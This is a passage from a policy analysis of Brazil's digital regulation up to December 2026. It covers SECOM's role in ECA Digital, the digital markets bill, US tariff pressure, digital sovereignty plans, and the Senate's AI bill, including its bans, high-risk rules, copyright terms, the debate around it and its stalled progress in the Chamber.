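Brant's secretariat was not the main government office behind ECA Digital. Secretaria Nacional de Direitos Digitais reports that it was the government's principal negotiator on the bill and that its head spoke at a Senate hearing in May 2024. The office has an interest in overstating its role, but the claim fits its mandate and its growth from four people to about 45 by the end of 2025.

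Brant's side contributed most clearly through work related to the law, such as guidance and media education. SECOM coordinated the guide to children's screen use, with seven ministries, 20 experts and support from UNESCO and the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana. The March 2026 decree made the media education strategy one of the instruments of a new national policy on children's rights online. It also guaranteed SECOM a seat on the committee that will run this policy and prepare a plan every three years. However, the Human Rights Ministry sets up the committee, and the ANPD enforces the law.

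SECOM has also promoted the law abroad. Its *ECA Digital* (2026) reports that the law was presented at a conference in the Philippines in November 2026. Brant's secretariat probably also helped shape the government's position while the bill was in Congress, because its mandate covers children's rights online, but there is no good evidence of which provisions it wrote or changed.

### The digital markets bill

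The Finance Ministry wrote the government's other major proposal, a bill on competition in digital markets. Its economic reforms secretariat held a public consultation in 2024, in which SECOM and the Justice Ministry took part. The government sent the bill to Congress in September 2025. The bill would amend the 2011 competition law and create a unit for digital markets inside CADE, the competition authority. CADE could designate the largest platforms as systemically relevant and set specific duties for each one. For example, it might stop an app store from favouring its owner's apps.

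This follows the aim Brant had praised in the EU's Digital Markets Act, though the Brazilian design leaves more to decisions about individual companies. The main objection is that CADE could restrict a company before proving that it had broken competition law. Critics fear this would give officials too much discretion and discourage investment and new services. Supporters answer that ordinary competition cases can take so many years that a dominant platform drives out its rivals before the case ends.

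### Pressure from the United States

Donald Trump announced a new tariff on Brazil in a letter to Lula on 9 July 2025. His main complaint was the criminal trial of Jair Bolsonaro, but he also accused the Supreme Court of illegally censoring American social media companies. The tariff of 40%, on top of an existing 10%, took effect on 6 August. According to Covington, the US administration also cited the court's decision on Article 19 as a reason for the tariff. In July, the US Trade Representative opened a separate investigation into Brazil's digital trade rules, Pix (the central bank's instant payment system), ethanol, deforestation and other subjects.

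Digital rules were therefore one grievance among several, and it is hard to say how much they mattered compared with Bolsonaro's trial. The American complaint about them has some basis, because US companies run most of the largest platforms in Brazil and are therefore the main companies affected by rules for large platforms. But the court's ruling and ECA Digital apply to any company offering the same kind of service, including Brazilian ones and the Chinese-owned TikTok.

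Trump exempted coffee, beef and some other foods from the tariffs in November 2025. The following February, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law he had used did not authorise tariffs. The trade investigation had a different legal basis, so the pressure on Brazil's digital rules could continue.

Brazil responded by requesting consultations at the World Trade Organization, offering credit to exporters and continuing to negotiate. Lula said that decisions by Brazilian courts were not negotiable. His government also went ahead with its digital agenda. He signed ECA Digital six weeks after the tariff began, sent the digital markets bill to Congress that month and issued the platform decrees in 2026. The broader bill on digital services was delayed. American pressure may have contributed, but the government had already lost one fight over platforms in Congress and had good reason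 to avoid another before the 2026 election.

Lula again argued for digital regulation at the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026, the day the Supreme Court closed its case. In Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026), he called it central to protecting fundamental rights. He described ECA Digital as one of the most advanced laws of its kind and cited a UNICEF finding that one in five Brazilians aged 12 to 17 had suffered sexual exploitation or abuse online.

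Görgen (2025), in *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais*, had seen the ruling, the American pressure and the outcry over Felca's videos as a "perfect storm" that could produce broader regulation of platforms. Brazil ended up with a court ruling, a child protection law and two decrees, but no general platform law. In 2022 Brant had described piecemeal regulation as a fallback in case Brazil could not agree on one framework.

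### Brant's assessment and digital sovereignty

Brant was nevertheless positive about the government's nearly four years of digital policy when Bitencourt interviewed him in September 2026. He acknowledged that the technology companies and the opposition had blocked the fake news bill, but pointed to ECA Digital and the Supreme Court's decision as successes. He also defended Brazil's resistance to American demands.

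This fairly describes how the rules have changed since 2023, but it is less useful as a measure of what Brant's secretariat achieved. Congress passed ECA Digital after a public scandal, the Supreme Court changed Article 19, and the Justice Ministry did much of the government's preparatory work on both. Neither change has been in force long enough to show whether children are safer or platforms spread less illegal content.

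Brant also said in the interview that digital sovereignty "goes well beyond the regulatory agenda". The term means a country's ability to set its own rules for digital services and to control the data and infrastructure it depends on. A country with strict laws may still keep its public records on servers controlled by a foreign company, or rely on software that a foreign supplier could withdraw during a dispute. The American investigation into Pix made this concern concrete, because Pix is a Brazilian public payment system that competes with foreign card companies.

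Other parts of the government control most of the tools for this wider agenda. In July and September 2025, Lula issued two provisional measures to attract data centres, one offering incentives in free trade zones and the other waiving three indirect taxes and the import tariff on certain equipment. Whether such investment strengthens sovereignty depends on who controls the servers and software, and under what conditions. Brazilian courts can more easily reach data centres on Brazilian soil, but Brazil still depends on foreign companies if they own and run them.

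### A digital ministry or super-secretariat

After Lula won re-election in October 2026, Görgen and Cravo (2026) argued in *Soberania digital* that his victory was an opportunity to create a system able to carry out the whole digital agenda. By late November, two plans for reorganising the government were circulating.

One is the presidential super-secretariat. Queiroz reported on 25 November that Miriam Belchior, the Casa Civil minister, was the favourite to lead it after former finance minister Fernando Haddad showed no interest. Its priorities would include data centres, critical minerals and projects for the ecological transition. It might also take over the PAC, the federal infrastructure investment programme that Belchior helped run from 2007. Queiroz, who clearly favours the idea, argued that the ministries and state technology companies contradict one another on digital sovereignty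 because each has its own interests.

Jornal de Brasília described the other plan, a digital government ministry that would include Serpro and Dataprev. It is unclear whether Lula would choose one plan, combine the two or carry out both.

These priorities have little to do with disinformation or media education, so Brant's secretariat could stay in SECOM with its current tasks. It would probably have less influence over digital sovereignty, because a minister with money to invest and direct access to Lula would set the main priorities. In 2022 Brant wanted some part of government to have an overall view of digital policy. The super-secretariat might provide one, but it would focus on investment and someone else would run it.

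Moving the secretariat into a new ministry would change more. It would separate policy on platforms and information from the office that promotes the government, and so answer part of the criticism of SECOM's role. The secretariat might also gain staff and closer contact with technical experts. But its work on journalism and media education could easily become a minor concern in a ministry busy with public services and two large state companies.

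As of 25 November, the government had not formally created the super-secretariat or settled its powers, structure, budget or programmes. Queiroz cited reports that some in the government were resisting the plan because ministries would need Belchior's approval for investments they now decide themselves. Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027.

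## The AI bill and the secretariat's part in it (2023–2026)

The AI bill began outside the government. A commission of jurists chosen by the Senate wrote the first draft in 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it as a bill in May 2023. The Chamber had already passed a much shorter bill, PL 21/2020, which the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, described in his June 2024 report as ten articles on the foundations, principles and guidelines for AI. Pacheco's bill went further by attaching duties to particular uses. According to a summary by the law firm Campos Thomaz (2023), its original list of high-risk uses included credit scoring, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and the administration of justice.

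A temporary Senate committee examined the bill together with seven others. It put off a vote in July 2024, and in September it heard the National Confederation of Industry and other witnesses on self-regulation. The committee approved Gomes's text on 5 December after the parties reached a deal. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the deal followed nearly 200 amendments. The full Senate passed the text five days later. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that only four senators registered opposition and that the text reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

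### Banned uses and high-risk systems

The Senate's text, which opens with the formula "The National Congress decrees", has 80 articles. It regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for, and bans:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights;
- judging from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they are likely to commit a crime;
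- helping to create or spread child sexual abuse material;
- illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by public authorities to decide who gets services;
- autonomous weapons;
- live biometric identification in public places, such as facial recognition by street cameras, with four groups of exceptions.

Other provisions of the bill weaken some of these bans. The bill does not apply to systems developed and used only for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons probably would not cover the armed forces. The ban on predicting crime overlaps with the high-risk list, which allows authorities to use profiling to predict offences under certain conditions, so a court would have to decide which uses are banned.

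The high-risk list has twelve items, including hiring and managing workers, selecting students, deciding who gets essential services, medical diagnosis, border control and emotion recognition. The list no longer names credit scoring, although a bank's system might still count if regulators treat credit as an essential service. A system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does not influence the decision.

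Suppose an employer buys a program that rejects job applications. Its developer has to test it, keep records and take steps against discriminatory bias, and the employer has similar duties when using it. They also need an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines the program's effects on fundamental rights and how to reduce the harm. The assessment has to be done before the program goes on the market and updated regularly afterwards. Its conclusions are public, except for trade secrets.

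A rejected applicant could ask for a free explanation in plain language, challenge the decision and request a human review. If she sued for damages and the way the program works made her case excessively hard to prove, the judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the other side. But the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The bill also lets companies replace human supervision with other measures if supervision would take disproportionate effort.

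For AI that is not high-risk, people would have the right to know they are dealing with an AI system, and rights to privacy and protection from unlawful discrimination.

### General-purpose models and copyright

Developers of general-purpose and generative AI, such as the models behind chatbots, would have to assess the risks they expect. Models with "systemic risk" would face stricter rules. The AI bill uses this term for possible harm to fundamental rights from a powerful model, whereas the fake news bill used it for risks from a platform's service. Before selling such a model, the developer would have to test it, document the risks it could not remove, use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models would not be exempt. AI-generated images, audio and text would have to carry an identifier showing their origin.

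The Senate's text goes further on copyright. In a letter that Pro-Música Brasil (2024) published in April 2024, music, publishing, audiovisual and news organisations asked senators to protect creators, and the text gives them much of what they wanted. A Brazilian novelist, for example, could refuse to let a company train a commercial model on her books, or demand payment, negotiating alone or through a collective body. The payment would have to be reasonable and take account of the developer's size and how far the model's output competes with her books. Universities, museums, libraries and similar institutions could mine works without permission for non-commercial research, provided they had lawful access and no ties to a for-profit AI provider.

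Foreign authors would receive payment only if their own country gave Brazilians equivalent protection. The bill is unclear on whether companies that trained their models abroad must pay. If they are exempt, the rules would apply mainly to developers in Brazil, who are generally smaller than the foreign companies that trained the leading models. If they have to pay, the rules would be hard to enforce and would probably annoy the United States again.

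News publishers would benefit too, which ties the bill to the secretariat's interest in funding journalism. But publishers and authors would first have to find out that a company had used their work. For this reason, the bill requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used. It also allows them to protect trade secrets, so a vague summary might be enough to comply.

### Oversight by the ANPD

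The ANPD would coordinate a national system of regulators. Each existing regulator would write and enforce specific rules for its own sector, while the ANPD would issue general rules and supervise sectors that have no regulator. Under the Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies, which is probably why the text "authorises" the executive to set up this system. The executive would have two years to give the ANPD the resources it needs.

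Fines under the AI bill could reach 2% of a group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation. ECA Digital has the same R$50 million ceiling but allows fines of 10% of revenue, so a medium-sized company could face a much smaller fine under the AI bill. The bill would also let regulators suspend a system or bar a company from processing certain databases.

The bans and the rules for general-purpose models would take effect 180 days after the law's publication, but the article on penalties, like most of the law, would take effect only after 730 days. For about a year and a half, a company could break a ban without facing a fine under this law, although victims could still go to court.

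### The secretariat's case for the bill

Marina Pita, one of the secretariat's directors, gave the clearest statement of its position in *Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides for the Chamber's committee on the bill. The slides are undated but cite a court decision from June 2025, after the bill had reached the Chamber. Brant has concentrated more on platforms, journalism and digital sovereignty.

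Pita praised the Senate for listening to many groups and improving the text. She called it flexible and designed for Brazilian conditions, with lighter rules for small companies and protections that depend on the level of risk. She noted that several suppliers often contribute to one AI service, and that opaque systems leave citizens at a great disadvantage against the companies that run them.

She supported this with cases from other countries. In the United States, a tutoring company paid US$365,000 after its hiring software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Italy's data protection authority fined a Glovo subsidiary €2.6 million and later €5 million over algorithms that excluded delivery workers without explanation or review. In Britain, the government withdrew an algorithm that set school-leaving grades in 2020 after it disadvantaged students at state schools.

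These cases show that the harms are real, and most of them fit the high-risk list well. They are less useful as evidence for this bill. None comes from Brazil, despite Pita's claim that the text suits the country, and the American and Italian authorities acted under existing laws. Brazil might address some of the same problems by better enforcing its own data protection and consumer laws.

Pita also argued that regulation need not hold back innovation, since health care is both heavily regulated and innovative. She cited the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology on its fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. If Bradford is right, Brazil can adopt some European rules without ending up with Europe's weakness in technology. The rules would still have a cost, which may be harder to bear in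 a country with scarce capital.

The slides also quote an article that would have required every developer of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression and information integrity before commercial release. Pita marked it as having been deleted on the Senate floor, though the official record of that session mentions only a drafting change to another article. The approved text still names information integrity among the law's foundations and would require companies to report serious violations of it. But without the deleted article, most developers of generative AI would have no specific duty to prevent those violations.

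### Other ministries

The Management Ministry approaches AI as a user. The bill would require public bodies to record who uses a high-risk system and why, publish their preliminary risk assessments, and stop using the system if they cannot remove or substantially reduce serious risks. Existing systems would have to comply within a reasonable period, which could mean a lot of work because the government already runs so many. Queiroz reported that some planned systems would be able to change official records through conversations with citizens, and that the government had not fully catalogued its databases. The ministry's planned governance policy could prepare agencies for the law or make parts of it seem less urgent.

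The Finance Ministry has concentrated on competition, through the digital markets bill. The two bills overlap in the role of CADE, the competition authority, which could order access to the training data of high-risk systems if it needed evidence of anti-competitive conduct. Pita's slides, by contrast, are mostly about discrimination and people's ability to challenge a decision. These aims are compatible, but if the Chamber is short of time, it can pass the competition rules and leave the rights for later.

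### A social network's recommendation system

The AI bill could also have changed how platforms distribute content, Brant's main concern in 2022. Suppose a 25-year-old woman pauses on a video about extreme dieting. The app's recommendation system predicts that similar videos will keep her watching and fills her feed with them. Each video may be legal, and she is too old for ECA Digital to protect her.

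During 2024, drafts in the Senate committee classified large-scale automated content recommendation by internet services as high-risk. Gomes removed it from the high-risk list during the final negotiations, and it is not in the approved text. Had it stayed, companies would have had to assess how their feeds affected users' rights, take steps to reduce the harm and publish their conclusions. These requirements would have resembled the risk assessments in the fake news bill.

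Under the approved text, the woman's feed is still an AI system, since the definition covers systems that produce recommendations. But the company would not need an impact assessment, and she would have no right to an explanation or a human review. She might argue that the feed falls under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which covers harmful effects as well as intentions, but she would have to show that the feed exploited a vulnerability and led her to harm herself.

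Article 77 further weakens her position. Under it, only a specific law may regulate aspects of online content that can affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. The bill lets regulators add high-risk uses, with possible harm to children as one of the criteria, but Article 77 would probably stop them from adding social media feeds. A platform could even argue that the article limits the bill's basic rights.

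There was a reasonable case for leaving feeds out. The rights attached to high-risk systems suit decisions such as rejecting a job application, but a feed makes thousands of small choices a day for each user, too many to review individually. The Senate could have dealt with this by requiring an assessment of the whole system without giving users a right to have each recommendation reviewed. Critics could still have objected that a regulator with power over recommendations would have influence over what people read, because the ANPD would have had to judge whether the company had done enough.

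This was the secretariat's second such defeat in two years. It could still pursue the same aim through the Supreme Court's rules on inadequate moderation systems and ECA Digital's limits on compulsive features, but the court's rules deal mainly with illegal content and ECA Digital with children. This leaves a gap, as one of Pita's examples shows. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Google's advertising system showed advertisements for highly paid executive jobs about 1,800 times to simulated male users and 318 times to otherwise identical female ones. The bill's item on recruitment might cover such a system, but a company could argue that the system was only recommending content.

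### Cost and innovation

FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, accepted that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty for companies and wanted clear rules that would promote innovation without giving up safety or fundamental rights. In the Senate, Vanderlan Cardoso proposed narrowing the high-risk article to avoid "unnecessary" regulatory costs and to exclude technologies that are not fully AI.

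The Senate's text includes several concessions to companies. Most could choose whether to carry out a preliminary risk assessment, and regulators could simplify or waive many of the later duties. Small companies and start-ups would get separate criteria and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they could test a product for a limited time under special rules. They would still have to compensate anyone they harmed.

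This flexibility also means that a start-up cannot yet calculate what compliance would cost, because the bill leaves the details of impact assessments, incident reports and exemptions to later regulation. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow rule-making at several agencies, but small ones may avoid high-risk products instead. The ANPD could reduce this problem by publishing simple rules early.

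### Weakened protections

Rights groups think the Senate conceded too much. The original bill, officially printed as the Senado Federal's *Avulso do PL 2338/2023* (2023), would have given people affected by AI systems in general the rights to information and explanation. The approved text limits the right to explanation to high-risk systems, so that right would depend on how a system is classified.

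Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, 2025), which had opposed Anatel as platform regulator, proposed changes to the articles on risk. One of its concerns was that small companies might develop high-risk systems under lighter rules and then sell themselves to large groups, in effect avoiding the law. This concern conflicts directly with the flexibility that Pita praised. A three-person start-up can sell hiring software to hundreds of employers, so the number of people a system affects is a better guide to the necessary safeguards than the size of its developer. The bill also requires regulators to consider the number of users, but lets them decide how much it should matter.

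Facial recognition was another major concern. André Fernandes, a member of the coalition, told Brasil de Fato that the text had improved but left gaps, and that the technology was especially dangerous in public security. The bill allows live identification in some criminal investigations, in searches for missing people, in response to immediate threats to life or more serious crimes in progress, and to arrest fugitives. Its use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, but the bill explicitly requires a judge's prior permission only for investigations.

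The exception for fugitives could undo much of the ban, because there are always people with outstanding arrest warrants and a camera can find them only by scanning everyone who passes. A city could therefore try to justify permanent surveillance, and residents would have to rely on the courts to stop it. Supporters can reply that police should be able to find a kidnapped child or a dangerous fugitive, and that Brazil would at least have national limits.

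### Delay in the Chamber

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He dropped that plan on 9 June. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) also reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Consulting the Senate was sensible because it will have the final word on any changes the Chamber makes.

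By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported in August that Ribeiro kept the subject on his agenda during the campaign. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

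On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) does not list the AI bill among the priorities. The same day, deputies gave urgent status to 16 bills, including one that would let police obtain platform users' data without a court order and another on taxing data centre services. A December vote on the AI bill was still possible but looked unlikely. Newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. The AI bill would survive the change because it came from the Senate, but the special committee would end with the old legislature.

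The Chamber did pass the Finance Ministry's digital markets bill that week, sending it to the Senate. In the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, Motta stressed that the text expressly forbids any interference in content moderation or freedom of expression. The Senate had made a similar concession in Article 77 of the AI bill. Congress seems much more willing to regulate technology companies when the rules don't cover content, the area where the secretariat most wants rules.

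### The rules that apply in the meantime

AI companies in Brazil already have to follow general laws. The data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made by a computer alone, such as refusing a loan, but does not guarantee that a person will do the review. Consumer and civil law cover compensation for harm. The chatbot rules under ECA Digital and the May 2026 restrictions on AI-made intimate images also apply. Pita had called for a precautionary approach to deepfakes because the harm happens quickly.

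Before the 2024 municipal elections, the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated campaign material. Startupi described the court's demands on companies for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe. The court can act faster than Congress because it issues binding regulations for each election, but these apply only to campaigns and don't protect, for example, job applicants rejected by an algorithm.

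Some public bodies are also writing rules for their own use of AI. The federal comptroller's office, CGU, published a mandatory AI policy on 4 December 2026, ten days after releasing an audit that found weaknesses in how the federal administration governs AI. The policy requires human supervision and information security and gives existing systems 180 days to comply, according to Queiroz (2026), in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas*. The policy covers only the CGU's own systems. A bill before Congress, PL 846/2026, would set AI governance rules for the whole public sector.
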